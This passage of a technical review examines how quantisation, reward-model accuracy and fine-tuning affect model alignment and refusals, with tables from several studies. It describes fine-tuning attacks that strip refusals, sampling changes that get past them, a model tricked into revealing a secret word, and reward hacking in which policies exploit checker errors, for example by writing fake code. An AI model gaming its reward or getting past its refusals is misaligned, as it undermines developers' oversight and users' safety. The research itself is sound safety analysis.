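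To separate the effect of the learning-rate schedule from that of the amount of data, they trained their own 160-million-parameter models. Once the learning rate had decayed, quantisation did similar damage to models trained on anywhere from roughly 10 to 100 billion tokens. In other runs, a higher peak learning rate led to less damage, even when the models performed about equally well before quantisation. Averaging the weights of several versions also reduced the damage. The likely reason is that a falling learning rate lets a model settle where the loss rises steeply in many directions, so a given rounding error does more harm. They measured this steepness and found that it increased along with the damage, but they present the causal link as a hypothesis.

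Later in SmolLM3's training, the damage from 3-bit quantisation grew during a stage devoted to reasoning, then shrank during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The released model, a weighted average of the preference-tuned version and an earlier one, lost less than either. Preference tuning therefore need not make a model more sensitive to quantisation. All these figures are for prediction loss and benchmark accuracy, not refusals.

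The learning-rate schedule could also explain some of the difference between the explicitly and indirectly taught students in the panda experiment, if decay makes fine-tuned adapters fragile as it does pre-trained models. Masud and Shefa raised the learning rate for five steps and then lowered it steadily until step 342. The explicitly taught students stopped at step 9, when the rate was still about 99% of its peak, whereas the indirectly taught ones trained until it was almost zero. Training explicitly taught students for all 342 steps, at a lower rate chosen so that they finished at the same preference strength, would help separate the effect of the schedule from that of the kind of data.

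Data cleaning can introduce the same problem. HH has about 161,000 training pairs. At 128 pairs per step, one pass takes about 1,260 steps, and removing a quarter of the pairs cuts it to about 940. The learning rate then falls over fewer steps and the weights probably change less, so cleaning could change the damage from rounding just by shortening training.

Flipping labels in place avoids this difficulty, because the prompts, responses, number of steps and schedule all remain the same. The weights will still move different distances, because consistent labels push them in a more consistent direction than contradictory ones do. That difference is part of the effect of label quality, so an experimenter should measure it rather than try to remove it. Training on the same data with a corrected loss from Wang and colleagues would add a useful comparison. In the example with 20% noise, the corrected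 loss should bring the margin from 1.21 back to 2.94, and the prediction implies that the resulting model would lose fewer preferences at 4 bits than one trained with ordinary DPO.

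## Does the accuracy of the reward model matter?

A more accurate reward model might train a policy whose preferences survive rounding better, but no published study appears to have tested this. Reward models are also language models, and developers often quantise them to save memory, so rounding could change which responses training rewards. Researchers have measured how rounding changes a reward model's choices, but they have not trained a policy on the changed choices.

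### Better reward models tend to train better policies

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) compared four reward models with about 7 billion parameters each in *Elephant in the Room*. They had GPT-4 relabel the HH dialogues, removed the toxic, ambiguous and empty pairs, and measured each reward model's accuracy on the cleaned test set. They then used PPO to tune the chat model Alpaca-7B with each reward model, keeping the settings identical. Human annotators compared the tuned models' replies with the dataset's preferred responses.

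| Reward model | Accuracy, cleaned HH | Accuracy, RewardBench | Tuned policy wins | Tuned policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 59.2% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 66.0% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 64.0% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 74.7% | 80% | 2% |

The more accurate a reward model was on the cleaned HH data, the better its policy performed. RewardBench, a general test of reward models, ranked Ziya-7B above Pythia-6.9B, although Pythia's policy did much better. Four reward models are too few to establish a rule, and they also differed in their training data.

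The average reward during training did not indicate how good the resulting policy would be. Beaver-7B gave the highest average reward but produced the worst policy, while Starling-7B gave the lowest and produced the best. Scores from different reward models have no common scale, so their averages can't be compared. For example, adding ten to all of Beaver's scores would raise its average reward without changing how it ranks responses.

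### What a benchmark score leaves out

Later work found that a reward model's accuracy predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores strongly predicted how well reward models did in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

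*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models trained better policies, but that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always do so. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, rewards tended to rise because the policy's answers got longer. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition.

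*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement. The reward models had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and reward rose steadily in both runs. However, one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests.

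A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to training, partly because training changes the responses it has to score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a shift in distribution, in which good predictions on the original responses don't guarantee good predictions on those the tuned policy produces. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of ordinary pairs but only 60% of pairs of very long replies. If the long pairs make up 2% of the benchmark, its overall accuracy is 94.3%. If training then makes every reply very long, its accuracy falls to 60%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore measures accuracy on the prompts used in training rather than on a general benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap". It reports that its own test, built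 around individual users' preferences, tracks the results of best-of-N and PPO more closely than other benchmarks do.

Malik and colleagues cite evidence that the spread of a reward model's scores across a policy's own answers, which accuracy does not measure, also affects reinforcement learning. If every answer to a prompt gets nearly the same score, training provides only a weak signal to favour any of them, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly.

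### From reward gaps to margins

The spread of the scores is probably what matters most for quantisation. The policy that maximises the usual KL-penalised objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so for two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

The left side is the tuned policy's margin. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model is equally likely to refuse or comply, a reward model that scores the refusal 0.1 higher gives the policy a margin of 1, and one that scores it 0.3 higher gives a margin of 3. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, so they get the same accuracy score on it. But if rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the margin, the first policy's refusal flips 16% of the time and the second's flips 0.1% of the time.

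Accuracy still determines which responses the policy learns to prefer. An inaccurate reward model with large gaps between its scores could give the policy a strong preference for the wrong responses, and a quantised copy would then preserve that preference very well. High retention is therefore desirable only if the 16-bit policy was well aligned.

This is an inference from the formula, and real training usually stops before reaching the optimum. The closest experiment is *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained Qwen models to reason and found that two post-training methods worked well even at 4 bits. It compared the effects of different ways of quantising on reasoning, but did not vary the accuracy of the reward signal or measure refusals.

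### Training with an uncertain reward

Two reward models trained on the same data can disagree, and the disagreement gives a developer some idea of which scores are unreliable. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten scoring layers on top of one shared model. The variance of the ten scores for each response ranged from about 3 to 14. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied from layer to layer, so the layers' scores differed by more than a constant offset.

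Their remedy is to make PPO more cautious where the reward is uncertain. They multiply the KL penalty on each response by the variance $\sigma_r^2$ of its reward, which changes the best policy to

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma_r^2(x,y)}\right)$$

If two responses have equally uncertain rewards, quadrupling the variance reduces the margin that training adds between them to a quarter. A policy trained this way should therefore have smaller margins on preferences where the reward models disagree, and lose more of those preferences when quantised, while keeping the ones where the reward models agree. That might be a reasonable trade-off, but nobody has tested it.

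The experiments included Mistral-7B in NF4 with double quantisation and LoRA adapters. Its rewards came from Gemini or DeepSeek, which rated each reply with a range between 1 and 100, where a wider range meant more uncertainty. The study used the ten scoring layers only for the much smaller GPT-2. For each source of rewards, it trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the cautious version, then counted how many scored below the untuned model.

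| Model | Source of rewards | Worse than untuned, ordinary PPO | Worse than untuned, cautious PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten scoring layers | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |

Caution made training more dependable but did not raise the average score. The effects on Mistral were tiny in absolute terms, because the ordinary policies' scores had a standard deviation of less than half a point on the 100-point scale. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, nearly half the ordinary policies did worse than the untuned model, so training had barely worked. The raters also judged how pleasing a text was to read, regardless of whether it was correct or useful, and that quality has little to do with refusing harmful requests.

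Every Mistral policy used the same kind of 4-bit base, with no 16-bit counterpart. The study therefore shows that PPO can run on a double-quantised model, but it does not measure whether a model keeps its alignment when quantised. The other work on reward-model accuracy described so far does not measure this either.

### Quantising the reward model itself

Developers already train policies with 4-bit reward models. *OR Else* (2026) put a small trainable scoring network on top of a frozen 4-bit Llama-3.2-1B and used this reward model for every policy in its experiments. The reward model ranked only 60–61% of pairs correctly, even among those it had trained on. The small base model, the frozen weights and the rounding could each have contributed to the low accuracy.

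The main evidence on how quantisation affects a trained reward model comes from *The Vulnerability Window*. It tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, six from the Skywork family and two from the GRM family, along with three chat models used as judges. Each was quantised with up to four 4-bit methods (GPTQ, simple rounding in groups of 128 weights, and NF4 and FP4 with double quantisation). The study then compared each quantised copy's choices with those of its 16-bit original on 2,985 RewardBench pairs. The table shows the results for the Skywork models under two of the methods.

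| Skywork model | 16-bit accuracy | Accuracy change, NF4 (points) | Flips, NF4 | Accuracy change, simple 4-bit (points) | Flips, simple 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 87.54% | −2.08 | 6.83% | −4.96 | 12.33% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.41% | −0.03 | 3.99% | −1.54 | 7.04% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.06% | −0.97 | 3.58% | −3.32 | 6.20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.20% | −0.90 | 2.38% | −0.34 | 3.02% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.91% | −0.44 | 1.24% | −0.60 | 2.28% |
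| Qwen3-8B | 95.08% | −0.20 | 1.21% | −0.74 | 1.61% |

The 1-billion-parameter model under NF4 is the clearest case of choices changing while accuracy barely moves. Its accuracy fell from 88.41% to 88.38%, a difference of one pair, but 119 choices changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

Such an even balance was unusual. Accuracy fell in all 30 combinations of reward model and method, and for the smallest model under simple rounding, 258 choices became warong while 110 became right. An accuracy test would have shown that drop. More choices became wrong than right because a good reward model starts with many more right choices than wrong ones. Among close decisions, the wrong ones were more likely to flip. For the same small model, rounding flipped 30.7% of the close decisions that had been wrong and 16.1% of those that had been right.

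Larger reward models flip fewer choices when quantised because their margins are wide relative to the rounding noise. In the Qwen3 series under NF4, rounding noise fell from 34% of the margins' spread at 0.6 billion parameters to 10% at 8 billion. GPTQ was less predictable. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it reproduced layer outputs about three times as accurately as simple rounding did, but flipped more choices (9.18%, against 7.04%). Preserving a layer's outputs on average therefore does not guarantee that choices with narrow margins stay the same.

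### Where the flip formula fails

The normal-noise formula predicted too many flips for every reward model, and sometimes too few for the chat models used as judges. For the 1-billion-parameter reward model under NF4, it predicted that 7.3% of held-out pairs would flip, and 3.8% did. For Qwen2.5-7B under NF4, it predicted 4.3%, and 4.8% flipped. The underestimate for Qwen2.5-3B, described earlier, was larger.

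Adjusting the formula for systematic changes in the margins did not fix it. Simple rounding shrank the smallest model's margins by about 40%, which resembles the shrinkage that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed. But adding shrinkage and a constant shift to the formula improved its predictions on held-out data in only 17 of 30 combinations.

Margins remain a good guide to which decisions will flip, but a poor one to how many. Counting the flips on 200 sample pairs predicted the flip rate on other RewardBench pairs with an average error of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.35 for the formula. The formula did better than counting when the new data differed from the sample. When both methods used RewardBench to predict the flip rate on a set of misleading mathematics answers, the formula was off by 0.59 points and the count by 3.40.

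### Picking one answer from 64

A flip matters only if the reward model's choice is used for something, as it is in best-of-N selection. The study tested this case by giving each reward model 64 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The 16-bit and NF4 versions of the 1-billion-parameter model, which had almost identical accuracy, picked different answers on 50.3% of the problems. Some of these differences occurred because several answers tied for the top score, and without the ties the figure was 34.5%.

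Most of the changes did not affect the final answer, because many of the 64 answers reached the same solution in slightly different ways. The final answer differed on only 4.5% of problems. The 16-bit version was right 0.8 percentage points more often, but the uncertainty range was −0.1 to 1.7 points.

Five other combinations of model and method followed the same pattern. Across all six, the selected text changed on 14.6–65.7% of problems, ignoring ties, and the final answer changed on 2.6–9.6%. The flip rate on RewardBench predicted the ranking of these changes by size better than the loss of accuracy did, though six cases are weak evidence.

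Selecting a different solution to a mathematics problem may not affect the result, since two differently worded solutions can share one correct answer. The study did not test selection among replies to harmful requests, where choosing a different reply could replace a refusal with a partial answer.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Some flips do more damage when the alternatives are designed to mislead. For each of 1,260 mathematics problems, the study paired one correct solution with three wrong ones that another model had written to be persuasive. A reward model failed a problem if it ranked a wrong solution first. The table shows the number of problems on which quantisation changed the outcome.

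| Reward models | Method | Newly fooled | No longer fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Skywork models below 4B | Simple 4-bit | 146 | 54 |
| Four Skywork models below 4B | GPTQ | 74 | 43 |
| Four Skywork models below 4B | NF4 | 73 | 35 |
| Skywork 8B | Simple 4-bit | 10 | 7 |
| Two GRM models | Simple 4-bit | 51 | 31 |
| Two GRM models | NF4 | 13 | 41 |

The smallest Skywork model accounts for much of the harm. Simple rounding raised the share of problems on which it was fooled from 5.9% to 10.5%. NF4 made the smaller Skywork models easier to fool and the GRM models harder to fool. Among the judges, NF4 made Qwen2.5-7B prefer the wrong solution more often and Mistral-7B less often. As with refusals in Kaya's experiment, neither the number of bits nor the method was enough to predict the direction of the change.

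Quantisation no longer made a significant difference when a stronger adversary, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote the wrong solutions and only the most attractive ones were kept. The 16-bit reward models already scored many of these wrong solutions above the correct ones, so quantisation had fewer correct rankings to reverse.

### Could a policy learn from the errors?

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model many thousands of times, and the policy adapts to whatever earns a high score. How the reward model's errors affect training therefore depends on whether they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

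The best evidence comes from tasks where a program or a judge marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose the checker wrongly rewards a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random. The average reward for a right answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With 20% errors of each kind, $J$ is 0.6, so the policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4, and a policy trained for a fixed time can end up worse than it would have with clean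 rewards.

Systematic errors can be far worse than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also rewarded any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it, kept most of its correct reasoning and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write imitation code with invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Rewarding every answer within a certain distance above or below the right one made learning level off. Rewarding only those on one side halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward but produced a worse policy. The initial error rate therefore did not predict the outcome.

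Rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because the policy found ways around it, in one case by switching to Chinese.

A quantised reward model makes the same error every time it scores the same response, so its errors are not random in this sense. They can still average out if they vary unpredictably across responses, because the policy then has no consistent error to exploit. But suppose rounding adds 0.2 to the score of every response that opens with "Sure". At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best policy adds 2 to the log-odds of such an opening, which multiplies its odds by 7.4. The error might barely change the model's benchmark score, because few benchmark pairs depend on how a response begins.

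Shrunken scores would have a milder effect. If rounding cuts all the gaps between scores to 60% of their size, as it roughly did for the smallest Skywork model, the effect is the same as raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.17. A policy that would have learned a margin of 3 learns one of 1.8, and the chance that later rounding of the policy reverses it rises from 0.1% to 3.6%. Quantising the reward model could therefore make the policy more vulnerable to its own quantisation. Some training methods rescale rewards to a fixed spread within each group of replies to a prompt, which would largely cancel the shrinkage.

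No evidence yet shows that policies exploit rounding errors in practice. The results with persuasive wrong answers show that these errors can favour either bad responses or good ones. The reward model's mistakes before quantisation may well matter more. The 1-billion-parameter Skywork model got about 346 of the 2,985 pairs wrong at 16 bits, nearly six times the 60 it got wrong only after quantisation to NF4.

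A developer who trains on a 4-bit reward model can check whether the policy is exploiting its quantisation errors by scoring a sample of the policy's replies with the 16-bit version every few hundred steps. The mean difference between the two scores should stay roughly constant if the errors average out, but the 4-bit scores will rise relative to the 16-bit scores if the policy is learning to exploit them.

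## Adapters and double quantisation: is the damage from rounding or from fine-tuning?

QLoRA rounds a model's base weights to 4 bits and trains adapters on new data. If the resulting model refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, either step could be the cause. More bits or a better quantisation method would reduce damage from rounding, but damage from the training data would remain even at 16 bits.

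### A safety test of four methods

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used four methods to quantise Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct to 8 bits and 4 bits. AWQ involves no fine-tuning. AQLM, as they used it, fine-tunes the model after quantising it. LLM-QAT trains all the weights with rounding already applied, and QLoRA trains only adapters.

Each method that involves fine-tuning used three datasets in turn. The benign one came from UltraChat, a large collection of harmless conversations. The indirectly harmful one had ten examples that contained no toxic content but taught the model to obey every instruction. The directly harmful one paired ten harmful requests with answers that fulfilled them. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. Before quantisation, the rate was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma.

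| Model and method | Benign, 8-bit | Benign, 4-bit | Indirectly harmful, 8-bit | Indirectly harmful, 4-bit | Directly harmful, 8-bit | Directly harmful, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 73.3% | 75.5% | 75.3% | 77.4% |
| Llama, LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 76.1% | 82.9% | 65.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama, QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 76.7% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemma, AQLM | 23.7% | 25.3% | 60.4% | 69.9% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
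| Gemma, LLM-QAT | 18.4% | 20.7% | 63.5% | 68.4% | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| Gemma, QLoRA | 37.1% | 39.4% | 64.0% | 68.6% | 58.9% | 61.3% |

The fine-tuning data affected the attack success rate far more than the number of bits did. Going from 8 bits to 4 raised the rate in all 18 comparisons, but only by 3.4 points on average. Replacing the benign data with the directly harmful data raised it by 40 points on average, and always by at least 21. The results for the indirectly harmful data are harder to compare with the others, because Chen and colleagues tested those models with a system prompt that required absolute obedience.

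Rounding cannot easily explain the QLoRA results on benign data. Rounding errors are about an eighteenth as large at 8 bits as at 4 bits. If rounding had caused Llama's 42-point rise at 4 bits, and its effect grew in proportion to the errors, the 8-bit version should have risen by about 2 points, but it rose by 41. Precision did matter more below 4 bits, where the rate for Llama with QLoRA rose to 67.3% at 3 bits and 82.0% at 2.

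Chen and colleagues do not make clear how much benign training these models received. They describe the benign set as ten random samples in one place and as the 200,000-conversation version of UltraChat in another, and they report a single pass over the data. One pass over ten harmless conversations seems unlikely to do so much damage, but one pass over all 200,000 could.

### AWQ was tested under different conditions

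AWQ has no training data to vary, so Chen and colleagues varied how the model sampled its replies. They changed the temperature, or restricted sampling to either the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$ (top-p). These changes are a known way to get past refusals, and they weakened the 16-bit Llama considerably.

| Sampling setting | Llama, 16-bit | Llama, AWQ 8-bit | Llama, AWQ 4-bit |
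|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 35.9% | 38.2% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

Under the same sampling, Llama's attack success rate was 25.1% for the original and 42.4% for the AWQ copy, a rise of 17 points. At a temperature of 0.95, the rise was 7 points. The rise appears to be 42 points in the main results because the original's 0.3% there came from different sampling. For Gemma, the 4-bit copies were 6–8 points above the original in every setting.

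The mismatch also undermines a comparison between methods. Chen and colleagues contrast AWQ's 42.4% with AQLM's 18.5% and conclude that fine-tuning on benign data limits the harm. But in a separate comparison across bit widths, they report 17.4% for 4-bit AWQ, which is about the same as AQLM and LLM-QAT, and only QLoRA's rate differs clearly from the others.

The 8-bit AWQ copies did almost as badly as the 4-bit ones, which is puzzling because no fine-tuning took place and the rounding errors were tiny. Hong and colleagues found no comparable loss in their 8-bit AWQ copy of a larger Llama 2 Chat. Some other difference between the AWQ copies and their originals, such as the software or the prompt format, may have contributed. If it also affected the QLoRA models, their similar results at 8 and 4 bits would be evidence against rounding as the main cause, but would not prove that fine-tuning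 caused the whole rise.

The text and tables of *Q-resafe* disagree in several places. For the directly harmful data at 4 bits, the text gives LLM-QAT rates of 83.7% on Llama and 67.5% on Gemma, while the table gives 71.2% and 52.9%. For AQLM on Gemma, the text gives 67.3% and the table 55.4%. A more detailed table in the appendix repeats the lower figures, so they are probably correct. The text also compares AWQ's 42.4% with the original model's 29.8%, but the 29.8% comes from a different sampling setting.

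### The missing 16-bit control

Separating the two causes requires the same fine-tuning on the 16-bit model. If $S$ is the attack success rate, the total rise splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{4-bit, tuned}} - S_{\text{16-bit, untuned}} = \big(S_{\text{16-bit, tuned}} - S_{\text{16-bit, untuned}}\big) + \big(S_{\text{4-bit, tuned}} - S_{\text{16-bit, tuned}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the harm from fine-tuning at full precision, and the second is the harm that quantisation adds. Chen and colleagues leave the 16-bit tuned entry blank for benign data, so neither bracket can be calculated. Kharinaev's audit found that QLoRA and other training-based methods weaken safety more than rounding alone, but here too it is unclear how much harm the training would have done at 16 bits.

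There are 16-bit entries for harmful data, but those for Llama are probably not a matched control. They are the same six figures, with two swapped, that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. That study used different harmful examples and its own test of 330 requests.

The Gemma figures have no such overlap. They show attack success rates after training on 10, 50 or 100 directly harmful examples.

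| Gemma version | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, fine-tuned | 42.3% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 58.9% | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 61.3% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 52.9% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| AQLM, 4-bit | 55.4% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

With 100 examples, 4-bit QLoRA raised Gemma's rate by 61.7 points from its original 9.2%, and fine-tuning at 16 bits raised it by 60.8, so quantisation added about one point. With ten examples, quantisation seems to have added 19 points, but the 8-bit version had nearly all of that gap too, so a difference in training, such as the learning rate or the use of adapters, is a more likely explanation than rounding.

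Qi and colleagues provide a rough substitute for the missing control on benign data. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat at full precision for one pass over each of three ordinary instruction datasets. The share of responses given the highest harmfulness rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly, and from zero to 18.8% with LLaVA-Instruct, which includes images. LLM-QAT and AQLM reached 16.9% and 18.5% on benign data at 4 bits, so fine-tuning alone could account for most of their harm.

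QLoRA's 42.3% is well above that range. Its training settings may be part of the reason, since Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. The two studies also used different conversations, test requests and scoring, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the damage from rounding.

Adapters can remove refusals even without quantisation. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard LoRA training on harmful data left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with attack success rates of 72–79%, and refusals collapsed similarly in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

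The size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its effect on refusals. Chen and colleagues expected quantisation to threaten safety because it alters the weights more than slight fine-tuning does. In Kaya's experiment, however, random errors as large as those from 4-bit rounding left average compliance almost unchanged. Qi and colleagues raised Llama's compliance rate to 50% with five training updates on ten harmful examples. Those updates were small, but they all pushed the model towards compliance.

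Calling the combined result "quantisation damage" hides whether rounding or fine-tuning caused it. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026), for example, lists 4-bit QLoRA among aggressive quantisation schemes that can substantially degrade safety. A developer who relied on that description might switch to 8 bits but keep the fine-tuning data that caused the problem.

None of this tests preference-data quality in the sense of label noise or coverage. Fine-tuning on a harmful answer trains the model directly to comply, while a mislabelled preference pair is one contradictory example among thousands. The assessment shows that bad fine-tuning data can overwhelm a model's earlier alignment at any precision, but not that better preference data would have made that alignment more resistant to rounding.

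### What the original QLoRA experiments measured

Dettmers and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for the 2023 paper that introduced QLoRA, and they concluded that data quality mattered far more than quantity. Their main example was OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 9,000 of its examples reached 87.0% of ChatGPT's score on a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4. The same base model trained on 450,000 examples from FLAN v2, a collection of academic tasks, reached 44.8%. The order reversed on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, where the OASST1 model scored 36.6% and the FLAN v2 model scored 44.5%, so "quality" here meant suitability for a particular use.

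The training was entirely supervised. Where a dataset ranked several responses, Dettmers and colleagues kept only the top one, so the models never learned from comparisons between responses. All their chat models used 4-bit bases with double quantisation, so comparing the datasets can't show whether better data reduces the damage from quantising.

Dettmers and colleagues give anecdotal evidence on refusal. Their largest model, Guanaco-65B, declined to reverse the words in a harmless sentence, and it revealed a secret word when told that the conversation was a game. On a test of social bias, where lower is better, it scored 43.5, against 66.6 for its untuned base. They credit the training data for that improvement, but they did not test a 16-bit version of Guanaco for comparison.

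### Reinforcement learning on a quantised base

More recent work has trained adapters on quantised models with reinforcement learning, which is closer to preference tuning, though nearly always on mathematics. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. These experiments use no reward model, so they can't show how reward-model accuracy affects a quantised policy.

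*QeRL* (2025) compared formats for the frozen base. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for two Qwen2.5 models after training.

| Frozen or trained base | What training changed | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | All weights | 84.4% | 91.2% |
| 16-bit | Adapters | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| NF4 | Adapters | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| MXFP4 | Adapters | 73.4% | 86.4% |
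| NVFP4 | Adapters | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| NVFP4 with added random noise | Adapters | 83.7% | 90.8% |

In this table, only NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format, beat the 16-bit base. The NF4 and MXFP4 models tied or did worse, although the accompanying text describes 4-bit models as consistently better than 16-bit ones when training adapters. The proposed reason for the gains is that rounding errors flatten the next-token probabilities, so the model generates more varied answers, including more correct ones to learn from.

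The same flattening could help or harm preference tuning. It would make a model that nearly always refuses a harmful request produce compliant answers more often during training. An accurate reward model would penalise those answers, giving the policy more training in refusal, but one that wrongly scored some of them above refusals would reinforce them. Reward-model accuracy might therefore matter more on a quantised base than on a 16-bit one, but this is speculation, and mathematics scores can't test it.

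*The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* compared QLoRA with quantising after training. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a mean reward on mathematics tests of 0.555 at 16 bits throughout, 0.554 with 4-bit QLoRA, and 0.527–0.533 when quantised to 4 bits after training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, QLoRA did worse than later quantisation, at 0.556 against 0.574–0.581. Rounding all the attention weights to 8 bits during training did worse still, at 0.496, barely above the untrained model's 0.473. These results depended more on when and how the rounding was done than on the number of bits.

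QLoRA needed a learning rate 100 times that of the 16-bit runs in the same study. Adapters often need higher rates than full training, so this doesn't mean the model as a whole changes 100 times as much. The higher rate is still a reason to test refusals after such training, even when the data is pure mathematics.

The numerical precision at which the model generates answers during training also matters. In *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B reached 86.96% on GSM8K when training and generation both ran at 16 bits. With both at 4 bits, it reached 82.03% in the HiFloat4 format and 73.31% in MXFP4. Most of the loss came from rounding activations during generation, and generating at high precision recovered nearly all of it. In *FP8-RL* (2026), an 8-bit copy of the model generates the answers, the trainer keeps full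 precision, and a statistical correction accounts for the mismatch.

These results make it plausible that preference tuning on a quantised base can compensate for some of the rounding. In *QeRL*, NVFP4 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by about 3 points before training, and adapter training closed the gap. But the training directly rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, which are easy to check. Refusal behaviour that the reward doesn't measure could deteriorate while the mathematics improves.

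### Separate adapters and merged ones

A QLoRA model behaves as it did in training only if the adapters stay separate or the merge preserves them. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on an NVFP4 version of Llama-3.1-8B to sort bank customers' questions into 77 types. Accuracy was 93.0% with the adapters separate, but fell to 55.6% when they converted the base to higher precision, added the adapters and quantised the sum again. As when Sandha and colleagues merged their adapter into a compressed release, the base weights were already values that the format allows, so quantising again largely restored them.

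Keeping the adapter separate avoids the problem but slows the model down. In a single test by Li and colleagues, it added 5.6% to the time taken to read a prompt and 24% to the time taken to generate a reply. They also tested two ways to merge safely. Rounding the merged weights at every training step reduced the loss to 0.2 points or less. Their own method trains only the scale of each block and leaves the 4-bit codes untouched, so merging introduces no change that wasn't already present during training.

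The effect of a bad merge on alignment depends on what the adapter changed. If the adapter made the model refuse, losing it would remove the refusals. If it added a harmless skill and weakened refusals as a side effect, losing it could bring them back. The merged model might then look safer than the version with the adapter kept separate, but lack the skill it was trained for. None of the merging studies measured refusals, so both outcomes are inferences.

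Sandha and colleagues point out that an ordinary adapter's training loss can keep improving while the weights that will ship stay exactly the same, so training curves won't reveal the problem. Even when they rounded during training, one run went 105 steps without changing any 4-bit codes in the layers stored at that precision, because its learning rate was too low for the format. A refusal test on the unmerged adapter would have measured a different model from the one users received.

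### Evidence on double quantisation

No published study appears to isolate the effect of double quantisation on alignment. Doing so would require comparing refusals from two copies of the same model that differ only in whether their scales are also quantised. The reward models in *The Vulnerability Window* and the Mistral policies trained by Banerjee and colleagues used NF4 with double quantisation, but neither study included NF4 without it. Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 23.9% for an NF4 copy of Llama, but do not say whether its scales were quantised too.

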